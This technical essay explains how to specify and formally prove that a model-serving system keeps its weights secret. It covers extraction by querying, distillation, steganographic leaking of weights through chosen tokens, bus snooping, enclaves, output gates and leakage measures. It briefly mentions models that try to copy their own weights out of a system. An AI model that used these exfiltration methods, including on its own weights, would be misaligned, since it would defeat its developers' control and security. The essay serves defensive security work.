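# Specifying and verifying the confidentiality of model weights in a system that answers queries

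## Model weights, query services and the secrecy problem

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its computation is determined by its architecture, which specifies the sequence of calculations, and its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers whose values are set during training. Most companies that sell access to such a model keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send queries over the internet. The weights are confidential if they stay secret while those machines answer queries. Specifying confidentiality means stating what the machines may reveal, precisely enough that someone can try to prove that a given system complies.

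Model weights are harder to protect than ordinary secrets. A password check reveals only one bit, whether the guess was right, but a query service exists to give answers, and it computes every word of them from billions of secret weights.

### From prompt to answer

A customer's software sends a prompt through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. The service splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The US research organisation RAND estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that three words make about four tokens. Every token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*).

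The server then runs the tokens through the model, which multiplies and adds its way through many layers of weights and ends with one score for each entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the most likely token is chosen more often.

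Next the server draws a token using a pseudorandom generator and a seed, a number that fixes the generator's output. One common method generates a number u between 0 and 1, adds up the token probabilities in order, and picks the first token at which the running total passes u. In the example, u = 0.7 gives the second token at T = 1 and the first at T = 0.5. Another method adds seeded noise to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest sum. With either method, the same probabilities and seed should give the same token. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that the token sometimes differs in practice, because hardware and software introduce small numerical differences between runs.

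The server appends the new token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. It can process the prompt in a single parallel pass (prefill), but it has to produce the answer one token at a time (decode), which is several times slower per token. Encryption can protect the weights in storage, but at every step the processor needs their actual values to calculate with them. The weight server is the hardware and software that have the weights in this usable form.

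Some services return only the sampled token at each step, while others also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities above, for some of the candidates. A token from a vocabulary of 160,000 carries at most 17.3 bits, a little over two bytes, whereas the full set of logits for the same step, at two bytes each, takes up 320 kilobytes.

### What a thief gains

A model's weights contain the results of nearly everything its developer has paid for. In 2024 RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run such a model once trained. Reproducing the weights independently takes computing power, data and know-how, while a thief needs only the architecture and hardware to run the model on. The architecture is hard to keep secret because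 many engineers have to know it, one of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the stolen file.

Theft also removes the safeguards. A developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts only while the model runs on its own machines. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had identical weights. Fable 5 was public and had broader filters to block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5, whose skill at cyberattacks had alarmed its makers, was available by invitation only. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have had Mythos 5 as well. A developer also cannot recall weights once others have copied them, so the secrecy problem disappears for open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Leung (2026) explains in *Moonshot AI releases full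 model weights of its Kimi K3* that anyone may download that model and run it on their own infrastructure.

Open models do, however, show how large the secret is. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and NVIDIA describes its weights as using MXFP4, a format with four bits (half a byte) per number, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download is 1.56 terabytes. The difference is probably due to the scaling factors that the format stores alongside the numbers and any parts kept at higher precision. A model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each would take 800 gigabytes. The usual range is therefore hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes. This size helps the defender, because a terabyte is harder to move unnoticed than a password. Egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time, rely on this.

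### Specifications and proofs

A formal specification states in mathematical language, with every term defined, what a system must do or must never do. "The weights stay secure" does not meet this definition, but "For every prompt and every seed, the server sends the client the sampled tokens and no other data" could become a formal specification once its author defines "sends" and "data".

Testing checks a system on some inputs, while formal verification aims to prove that a mathematical description of the system satisfies the specification for every input. For large programs, such proofs run to many thousands of steps, too many for a person to check reliably, so people write them in a formal language and use a program called a proof checker to examine every step. The result is a machine-checked proof. The checker applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, so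 authorship does not affect its validity.

The proof checker certifies that the system has a property if certain assumptions hold. Some of these assumptions concern the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the real machine to have the property. A proof about a program's source code, for example, leaves the compiler in the trusted base, because a faulty compiler could turn correct source into leaky machine code. A proof about the machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base but not the processor. The trusted base also includes the proof checker, which is one reason its designers try to keep the part that must be correct small. Other assumptions concern the attacker. If the mathematical description doesn't include time, the theorem is still valid but doesn't cover what an attacker could learn by timing the answers.

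Rinberg and colleagues prove upper limits on how much data an attacker could smuggle out through a model's answers, under several sets of assumptions about the attacker. They separately state which parts of the system their scheme has to trust. Anyone who wants to rely on one of these limits has to compare the assumptions with an actual data centre, which a proof checker cannot do.

The property itself may also be the wrong one. A proof can be flawless, its assumptions true, and the secret gone all the same.

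### A server with two parameters

Suppose the secret model is the straight line y = ax + b, with weights a and b. A client sends x and receives y. The specification requires the server to return exactly ax + b for every x, to send nothing else, and to hold a and b in memory that no other program can read. Suppose also that someone has proved that the server meets this specification, down to the level of its transistors.

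The client sends x = 0 and receives 5, which is b. The client sends x = 1 and receives 8, which is a + b, so a is 3. Any two different inputs would have done:

a = (y₁ − y₂) / (x₁ − x₂), and then b = y₁ − ax₁.

Nothing malfunctioned. The server met its specification on both queries, and the attack consisted of using it.

The specification has to allow the answers to depend on a and b to some extent, and it has to define how much and in what form. Requiring the answers to reveal nothing about a and b would amount to noninterference, the property that changing a secret changes nothing an observer can see. A server that satisfied noninterference towards its own clients would have to give the same answers for every possible line, so it would be useless as a model.

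How much a client can learn about the weights depends heavily on the form of the reply. Suppose the server reports only whether y = ax + b is positive, with a = 3 and b = −6, so that the answer changes from no to yes at x = 2. A client can find that point by bisection, starting with 0 (no) and 5 (yes) and repeatedly querying the midpoint of the interval in which the answer changes. Ten more queries narrow the interval to about 0.005. But no number of queries will reveal a and b, because other pairs, such as 6 and −12 or 1.5 and −3, produce exactly the same replies.

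Whether this server keeps its secret depends on what the owner wanted to protect. The two numbers are permanently safe, but the client can now predict the server's reply to almost any future question and no longer needs the server. Distillation has a similar effect with language models. A developer trains one model on another's answers, and the trained model acquires similar abilities without the developer ever having the original weights.

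Any weight server therefore raises two separate questions: whether it releases only what its owner meant it to release, and whether that intended release is already too much. A proof about the implementation can settle the first question. Even a perfect implementation would leave the second open, because it concerns the release function, the declared computation whose result may leave the server.

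Two queries are not enough to recover a real model's weights, because real models are nonlinear and sampling hides most of each calculation. If a client sees only sampled tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000, each token carries at most 17.3 bits, so the client needs at least 720 billion tokens to determine an arbitrary file the size of Kimi K3's. This bound gives little assurance because it covers only exact copies of a file that cannot be compressed. Someone who wants one layer of the model, a rough approximation, or just its abilities may need far fewer tokens. A service that returns logits can also reveal many more bits per step.

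### Clients and intruders

The attacker in the two-parameter example is a client, someone who can only send queries and read the answers. There may be many clients, and they may be patient and well funded. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said that China-based AI companies were using distillation against American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

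An intruder controls part of the server, perhaps through a software flaw, a stolen administrator's password or a job at the company, and can read memory that no client sees and change what the server sends. Copying the weights file directly would be conspicuous, so Rinberg and colleagues study a quieter method, steganography, the hiding of one message inside another. Where several next tokens are plausible, a tampered server can choose among them to encode pieces of the weights, and an accomplice posing as an ordinary customer collects the text. The server can also send out a lot of data. In their example, an intruder could take a one-terabyte model in roughly a day from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day.

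The intruder and the client call for different defences. The paper proposes recomputing the answers on a separate, trusted machine with the same seed and flagging tokens that the honest model would have been unlikely to produce. This works against the intruder, because hiding a message in the output makes it differ from what the weights and seed would produce. It does not stop a client who extracts information from correct answers, and the paper expressly excludes the case in which a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour. Coarser answers or a quota on queries would hinder the client in the two-parameter example, but would barely affect an intruder who can read a and b from memory.

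An incident from 2026 shows why whether someone counts as a client should depend on what they can do, whatever rule they broke to gain access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. This access stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, running without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The breach was serious, but the contractors were still clients, because they could query the model and no one took any weights.

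A client can also become an intruder if the serving software has a bug that lets a specially built prompt run the attacker's code. RAND lists this route as prompt-triggered code execution. A proof is well suited to ruling it out.

### RAND's security levels

Discussions of weight theft usually grade defences on a scale from the same 2024 RAND report, which is based on interviews with 32 experts and a catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights, from guessed passwords to armed break-in. The scale has five security levels, defined by the attackers that a system can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. SL5 concerns the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and RAND says only that a system at this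 level "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND judged SL5 out of reach at the time. A first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to set out requirements for that level.

Several of the scheme's measures apply directly to a weight server. From SL3 up, the code that accesses the weights should be minimal and offer only simple forms of access, and the service should limit the number of queries per account. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on output rate. SL5 adds formal verification of key hardware and constant-time answers. It also disconnects the stored weights from every outside network "except for production use", an exception that covers a server answering customers.

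The levels describe attackers and protective measures but do not define what counts as a leak, so a developer cannot prove mathematically that a system meets "SL4". RAND warns that a workable extraction or distillation attack could defeat otherwise comprehensive security. Its experts largely agreed that nobody yet knew how feasible such attacks were.

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3 in RAND's assessments. Reuters could not verify this, according to its account in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems when making the assessments. However, Anthropic's own risk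 report of August 2026 had said that its safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws.

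## Drawing the boundary: what is secret and who can observe it

RAND's levels grade attackers, but a proof needs more exact terms. A specification must first list the secret data, the people and programs that can observe the system, and the interfaces they can observe it through. A proof checker can't detect entries missing from this list.

### An example server

Suppose a weight server holds 1 terabyte (TB) of weights, uses a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and sends out about 1 TB of answer text a day. These are rough assumptions, not any particular company's figures, although Kimi K3 is of similar size.

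At two bytes per weight, the model has 500 billion parameters. At about four bytes of text per token, the server produces 250 billion tokens a day. Each token carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits, so a day's answers can carry at most 4.4 trillion bits, or 0.55 TB. An intruder who could choose every token would need almost two days to send out the whole model.

### What counts as secret

The weights file is the obvious secret, but smaller versions of it can be worth nearly as much. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. Going from two bytes to four bits per weight would shrink the example model to 250 gigabytes (GB), often with little loss of ability. AI companies also sometimes still keep copies of the weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to the talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

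Developers often specialise a model with a low-rank adapter, which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W′ = W + BA. If the base model's weights are public, only the adapter is secret. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, and B and A have an inner dimension of 16, the adapter contains 262,144 numbers, 0.4% of the 67 million in W. Adapters for every matrix in the example model would take up about 4 GB.

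Decryption keys are smaller still, typically 256 bits. Anyone who has both the key and an encrypted copy of the weights can recover the model.

| Secret | Size | Tokens needed to carry it | Time at the example server's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes each | 1 TB | 450 billion | 1.8 days |
| Four-bit copy | 250 GB | 110 billion | 11 hours |
| Adapters | 4 GB | 1.8 billion | 10 minutes |
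| Decryption key | 32 bytes | 15 | less than a second |

A cap on output that delays the theft of the weights by months would do nothing for the key.

The server also produces secrets as it works. Activations are the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. At many points the model multiplies a vector of activations x by a weight matrix to get y = Wx. Suppose an observer records both x and y for 8,192 tokens, and W has 8,192 columns. Putting the vectors side by side as the columns of two matrices X and Y gives Y = WX, so

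W = YX⁻¹

as long as X has an inverse. This is the attack on the two-parameter server again, on a larger scale. Rounding makes the result approximate, and further tokens would improve it. One long prompt could therefore expose a whole matrix to someone who can read the server's working memory.

The key-value cache needs similar care. It stores two vectors per layer for every earlier token, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Each vector is the product of a weight matrix and the token's activations, so an observer who sees the cache needs only the matching activations for enough tokens to solve for the matrix.

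No list of this kind is ever complete, so a specification is safer with a general rule that every value computed from a secret is also secret until the release function releases it. Under this rule, the answers start out secret too. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* includes outputs among the assets to protect because an adversary could use them for distillation or reverse engineering. But that standard describes a network with no outside connections, whereas a public service has to give its outputs to strangers.

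### Who can observe the server

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divide a data centre into four zones, for access, computing, storage and management. Going through the zones and asking who can see into each one turns up more observers than the clients:

- Clients see the answers and when they arrive.
- Tools that the model calls, such as a search engine, receive text that the model wrote. This text depends on the weights, and it leaves by a different route from the reply.
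- Network watchers see the size and timing of messages even when they can't decrypt them.
- Co-tenants are other customers whose programs share the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a GPU's memory isn't properly cleared after a task, the next tenant may be able to read what is left.
- Cloud operators control the host machines and can physically reach them.
- Administrators have their own way in. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small processor that works independently of the operating system, sits on a separate network and can change how the machine starts up. People who read logs belong here too.

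The list of possible observers may need to include the model itself. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents as insiders, and the *SL5 Standard* covers models that try to copy their own weights out of the system.

The specification also has to state what each observer can do. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design that divides a model's work between protected hardware and ordinary GPUs, lists the user as someone who should not learn the weights. It treats this goal as easily achieved because the model runs remotely, but it excludes from its scope theft through carefully chosen prompts, which is the user's main method of attack.

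### A true theorem with a missing observer

Suppose the two-parameter server has a = 3 and b = 5. Let R(w, x) be the permitted answers when a server with weights w receives queries x, and let V(w, x) be everything the client sees. Someone proves the following for all weights w and w′ and all queries x:

if R(w, x) = R(w′, x), then V(w, x) = V(w′, x).

This means that two models that give the same answers look identical to the client, who therefore learns nothing beyond the answers. Suppose that when the server starts, it copies a and b to its processor over a cable to which a technician has attached a recorder. The technician reads 3 and 5, and so learns the secret. The theorem is still true because V covers only the client.

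Researchers have carried out this attack on real hardware. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network without loss by recording traffic on PCIe, the link between a server's main processor and its GPU. Serving software makes such recordings easier to interpret because it stores weights in large contiguous blocks and reads them in a predictable order.

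A second theorem about the technician alone may not be enough either, because observers can pool what they see. Suppose the owner encrypts the weights, written as a string of bits w, with an equally long random key k, to give c = w ⊕ k, where ⊕ flips the bits of w where k has a 1. A storage administrator who sees only c learns nothing about w, and neither does a key administrator who sees only k. But if they combine c and k, they can compute c ⊕ k = w. A specification therefore has to identify the groups of observers that might collude and treat each group as a single observer.

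### The enclave design

Jain and colleagues trust the operating system and drivers but distrust the hardware around them. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, reverses this because it is an area that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for a weight server built on enclaves. (Pattern Labs, a security company, is now called Irregular.) The authors assume that an attacker may control every machine, network and storage system outside the enclave. The weights stay encrypted until the enclave obtains the key:

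1. The enclave starts, and the hardware signs an attestation document containing a fingerprint of the loaded program and a new public key.
2. The enclave sends this document to a key management service.
3. The service checks the signature and the fingerprint, encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
4. The enclave opens the reply, decrypts the weights and starts answering queries.

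This protects the weights, and optionally the customers' prompts and answers, from the cloud operator and co-tenants, but the owner has to trust the chip makers, the hardware's signing key, the program inside the enclave, the tools that built it, and the key service. If the cloud provider runs the key service, an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without compromising the enclave. The list of observers should therefore include anyone who can edit that policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest levels as requiring the key service to run inside the enclave.

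The whitepaper covers the weights only during inference, so it excludes threats such as an insecure backup. It also excludes the connections between accelerators, which the example server needs. An NVIDIA B200 has 183 GB of usable memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*), so 1 TB of weights needs at least six of them, with activations travelling between them. The B200's confidential mode encrypts these connections.

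Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are, while Jain and colleagues write that the hardware controls who may read the memory but leaves its contents unencrypted. The second account seems more likely, because Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security guarantee as given, and the *SL5 Standard* notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Researchers have also broken enclaves through the hardware, so a specification that relies on an enclave needs to name the attacks it assumes will not happen.

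Confidential mode slows the system only modestly if engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, compared the same machine with the mode on and off and found that throughput fell by about 1 to 3%, but by 30 to 40% with unmodified serving software. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives an overhead of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Jain and colleagues cite 10 to 20% extra latency, which is a different measure. Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU profiling to prevent leaks.

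NVIDIA now proposes using enclaves to run models on a customer's premises while the model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights. The customer is then both the client and the party with physical access to the machine, so the specification has to treat the two as one observer.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

In 2024, RAND judged its highest security level out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built facilities at that level and argues that organisations can build them today with proven technologies. It also recommends that organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that nobody had built one yet.

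The design divides the facility into strictly separated partitions connected by data diodes, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Formally verified protocols govern what crosses. One common kind of diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can make it carry data backwards. But a query service must receive prompts and send answers, and a diode on the outgoing connection would let weights out as readily as answers, because it restricts only the direction of the data.

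This design requires the owner to trust the physical separation, the diodes, the proofs about the protocols, and the people who build and enter the facility. It aims to protect the model's weights, its algorithms and the data in its queries against attackers up to the most capable states, a wider set than commercial enclaves are meant to stop.

This makes the facilities less convenient for users. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as constraints, and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation that appears to describe the same project, chose intermittent service that tolerates delay, no networking and minimal staff on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system offers limited benefit.

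Customers of a commercial service expect immediate replies, frequent new models and tools that reach the internet, and the RAND design gives up much of that. Data volume isn't the obstacle, because the example server's 1 TB a day averages only 93 megabits per second, less than many home connections can carry.

### A small gate at the exit

A full inference stack is hard to prove secure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a flaw in any software inside the enclave, including the Linux kernel, the container software and libraries such as PyTorch, endangers the enclave. The kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code. GPU drivers and firmware add more, much of which outsiders can't inspect, and all of this code changes often.

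An output gate avoids most of this work. It is a small component on separate hardware, holds no weights, and sits on the only path by which answers leave. In the example server, the inference stack would send the gate a record with a request number and a token number between 0 and 199,999. The gate would check that the token number is in range, that the request is open, and that the answer has not reached its length limit. It would then look up the token's text in a public table, forward it for delivery to the client who made the request, and drop everything else. Ordinary software beyond the gate could handle encryption and delivery, because whatever reaches it has already been released.

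The gate's logic might fit in a few hundred lines, with no GPU driver or floating-point arithmetic. Someone could then prove that the gate passes only valid tokens for open requests, and no more than the limit for each request, even if an attacker completely controls the inference stack. The inference stack would then no longer be part of the trusted computing base for this property.

Classified networks have long used comparable devices. *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems* (Loughry, 2014) describes machines for the occasional transfers that a strict security policy would forbid. The AI gateway in Guo and Tomlinson's draft is also a chokepoint, but it would be much harder to verify because it routes requests, balances load, counts tokens and filters content.

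The gate cannot verify that the tokens are the ones the model would have produced. An intruder using steganography would hide data in valid tokens, which would pass the gate, and the 15 tokens that carry a decryption key would fit into almost any answer. To check the tokens, the gate would have to recompute them with the weights and another inference stack, so it would no longer be small. It also cannot check whether correct answers reveal too much.

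The gate also controls only the traffic that passes through it. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety organisation MIRI, explains that network taps, devices that could monitor data centres under an international agreement, must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. In the example server, every tool call must likewise go through the gate, as well as every reply. The management controllers have their own network cables, and a proof about the gate does not cover traffic on those cables.

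## Choosing the security property

A specification needs a security property as well as a list of secrets and observers. A security property is a statement about the server that is either true or false and that someone could try to prove. The main candidates differ in how much they let a client learn about the weights, and some allow far more than their names suggest.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) models a system as a machine that receives commands from users, changes its state and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands leaves the second group's output unchanged.

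On a weight server, the secret command is the owner's instruction to load the weights. If deleting it never changes what an observer sees, then loading different weights never changes it either. This gives the two-run form of the definition. Let V(w, x, r) be everything an observer sees when a server with weights w receives the prompts x and samples its answers with the seed r. Noninterference requires, for all weights w and w′, all prompts x and all seeds r:

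V(w, x, r) = V(w′, x, r).

As with the two-parameter server, no useful model can satisfy this towards its clients. A trained model would have to give the same replies as an untrained one, and anyone could compute those replies from x and r without the weights.

Noninterference is still the right property for observers who should learn nothing, such as a co-tenant on the same hardware. A specification can require noninterference towards the co-tenant and a weaker property towards the client, as long as they are not the same person.

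Goguen and Meseguer also noted that their approach does not address people who infer unauthorised information from information they are authorised to have. The client who worked out a and b from two correct answers made this kind of inference.

### Access control

The simplest alternative is to control who may read the weights. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) formalises access control as the requirement that every operation be consistent with the rights of whoever requested it. For a weight server, the rule might be that only the inference program may open the weights file. An implementation could satisfy this rule and still leak all the weights, because the rule does not stop the inference program from sending them to a client after reading them.

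Another of the example rules forbids a system to write to the network after reading from a file. This is too strict for a weight server, which has to read its weights before it can answer, so it could never answer a query.

Access control is still useful because it keeps every other program away from the file. A monitor can also enforce access control by watching a single run and stopping it at the first violation, which isn't possible for noninterference.

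### Secrets that pass through a gate

Many security policies are transitive, meaning that if A may inform B, and B may inform C, then A may inform C. The output gate needs an intransitive policy, under which the weights may influence the gate and the gate may influence the client, but the weights may not influence the client by any other route. The corresponding property is intransitive noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer's definition already allowed for such policies. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, endorsed a later formulation by Haigh and Young, but argued that their theorem for proving that a system satisfies it was incorrect, and constructed a different theorem.

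The test again deletes commands from a sequence, but it keeps those whose effects could have reached the client along permitted routes. Suppose the following happens:

1. The inference stack computes a first token.
2. The gate forwards it.
3. The inference stack computes a second token.
4. The client looks at the screen.

The test keeps step 1, because the gate acted after it, and deletes step 3, because the gate did not act again before the client looked. To pass, the system must show the client the same thing with or without step 3. It would fail if the client could read the second token early from shared memory.

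This property rules out routes around the gate, but it doesn't limit what the gate forwards. A gate that sent the weights file to the client piece by piece would satisfy it. Someone has to prove separately that the gate forwards only permitted tokens.

Shared scheduling can also leak information. A scheduler decides which program runs next, so it can influence every program on the machine. In *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues therefore require that no program can influence the scheduler, since the scheduler would otherwise pass information from any program to any other. An inference server usually breaks this rule, because it processes many clients' requests together and a long answer can delay the next request. The length of an answer depends on the weights, so the scheduler's decisions do too. The specification must either fix the schedule in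 advance or allow clients to learn something about the lengths of one another's answers.

### Observational determinism

Observational determinism requires that if two runs look the same to an observer at the start, they keep looking the same. The client can see the prompts at the start but not the weights, so a useful model fails this test for the same reason it fails noninterference. A server that picks its random seeds in secret fails even if its weights never change, because the same prompt can produce two different answers.

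A relaxed form is more useful. Let R(w, x, r) be the answers that the server is meant to release. The condition from the technician example, with a seed added, is:

if R(w, x, r) = R(w′, x, r), then V(w, x, r) = V(w′, x, r).

Researchers call one version of this condition delimited release. It catches many real faults. Suppose the two-parameter server correctly answers the query x = 0 with b but also sends a + b as a checksum. The models (3, 5) and (4, 5) both give the answer 5, but their checksums are 8 and 9. The condition fails, as it should, since the client has learned more than the answer.

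But the condition weakens as queries accumulate. After the queries x = 0 and x = 1, no two different models give the same pair of answers, so the "if" part is never true for different models, and the server could print a and b in plain text without violating the condition. This does no harm in the example, because the client could calculate both numbers anyway. With a large model it could be disastrous, because the server could satisfy the condition and still print weights that the client had no practical way to calculate. Billions of answers might determine those weights in principle, apart from reorderings that make no difference, but recovering them from the answers would take too long.

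### Comparison with an ideal service

Cryptographers use a stronger kind of definition that accounts for computing time. It starts from an ideal service, an imaginary machine that holds the weights, draws its own random seeds, returns R(w, x, r) and reveals nothing else. The real server is secure if an attacker learns nothing from it that they couldn't have computed from queries to the ideal service.

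To make this precise, the definition uses a simulator, a program that can query the ideal service but has no other access to the weights. For every efficient attacker there must be an efficient simulator such that, for all weights w,

what the attacker sees at the real server ≈ what the simulator produces,

where ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage.

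Suppose a network packet reveals how many letters a token has. The simulator receives the same token from the ideal service and can count its letters, so the packet reveals nothing new. If the packet also contained the first byte of the weights file, the simulator usually could not produce that byte, and the proof would fail.

The author has to limit the simulator in two ways. First, it may send only the prompts that the attacker sent. Otherwise it could send the two-parameter service an extra query, compute a and b, and imitate a server that leaks both after one query. Second, it must run in a reasonable time, which closes the loophole in the previous condition. If nobody can feasibly calculate the weights from the answers, the simulator can't either, so a server that prints the weights counts as insecure.

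A theorem about information leakage supports this approach. It describes a system as a channel, which is a table of the probability of each observation for each possible secret. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, cites a proof that channel A never leaks more than channel B, whatever the attacker already knows or wants, if and only if A is equivalent to B followed by some post-processing. If A is the real server and B is the ideal service, both answering a fixed list of prompts, then the post-processing is the simulator, although the theorem doesn't limit its computing time.

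The first of the two questions about a weight server is whether it releases only what its owner meant it to release. The simulation-based property captures this about as well as any definition can. But the two-parameter server fully satisfies it even though the client learns both parameters.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Quantitative information flow is an attempt to measure how much a permitted answer reveals. It treats the secret as a random variable whose probabilities represent the attacker's prior beliefs, and calculates how much an observation changes those beliefs.

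Shannon leakage uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all possible values of the secret. The leakage is the entropy before the observation minus the average entropy after it.

Min-entropy leakage instead measures how much easier the secret becomes to guess after an observation. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) traces the approach to a 2009 proposal by Geoffrey Smith. Let p₀ be the attacker's best chance of guessing the secret in one try before the observation, and p₁ the average chance afterwards. The leakage is log₂(p₁/p₀).

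Suppose the secret is a single weight that is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the server reveals only whether it is 3. The entropy is 2 bits before the reply. After the reply, it is 0 if the weight is 3, which happens a quarter of the time, and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits otherwise. The average remaining entropy is 1.189 bits, so the Shannon leakage is 0.811 bits, a result that also appears in *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012). Min-entropy leakage depends on the chance of guessing the weight correctly, which doubles from 1/4 to (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2, so the leakage is 1 bit. A server that revealed the weight itself would leak 2 bits by either measure.

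The two measures can differ greatly. Smith argued that Shannon leakage can hide a serious risk. For example, suppose one server sends an entire 256-bit decryption key if the key's last three bits are zero and otherwise sends only "no", while a second server always sends the key's last 32 bits. Their Shannon leakages are almost equal, at 32.2 and 32 bits. But an attacker has about a 1 in 8 chance of getting the key from the first server, and a 1 in 2²²⁴ chance of guessing it from the second server's output. The min-entropy leakages are 253 and 32 bits, which describe the danger much better.

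Both measures obey a simple limit: a channel with N possible outputs leaks at most log₂ N bits. For min-entropy the proof takes one line. Write p(w) for the probability of secret w, and p(o | w) for the probability of output o given that secret. Then

p₁ = Σₒ max_w p(w) p(o | w) ≤ Σₒ max_w p(w) = N p₀.

So p₁/p₀ is at most N. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves the same limit for Shannon leakage by showing that the leakage can't exceed the entropy of the output, which is at most log₂ N. In the example with four weights, the yes-or-no server has two outputs, so it can leak at most 1 bit.

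Randomness can bring the leakage below this limit. Alvim and colleagues use a channel with three secrets and four outputs, which could represent three candidate models and their probabilities for four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Model C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

The greatest possible min-entropy leakage, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the largest entry in each column. Here the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2, so one token leaks at most 1 bit, which is less than the general limit of log₂ 4 = 2 bits for four possible tokens.

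The protection from sampling noise weakens as a client repeats queries. According to the *Preface to the special issue on quantitative information flow*, Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini showed that if all secrets are equally likely at first, the leakage from repeated, independent observations of the same secret approaches the logarithm of the number of distinct rows in the table. The three models have different rows, so the leakage approaches log₂ 3, and a client who keeps asking will eventually know which model is answering.

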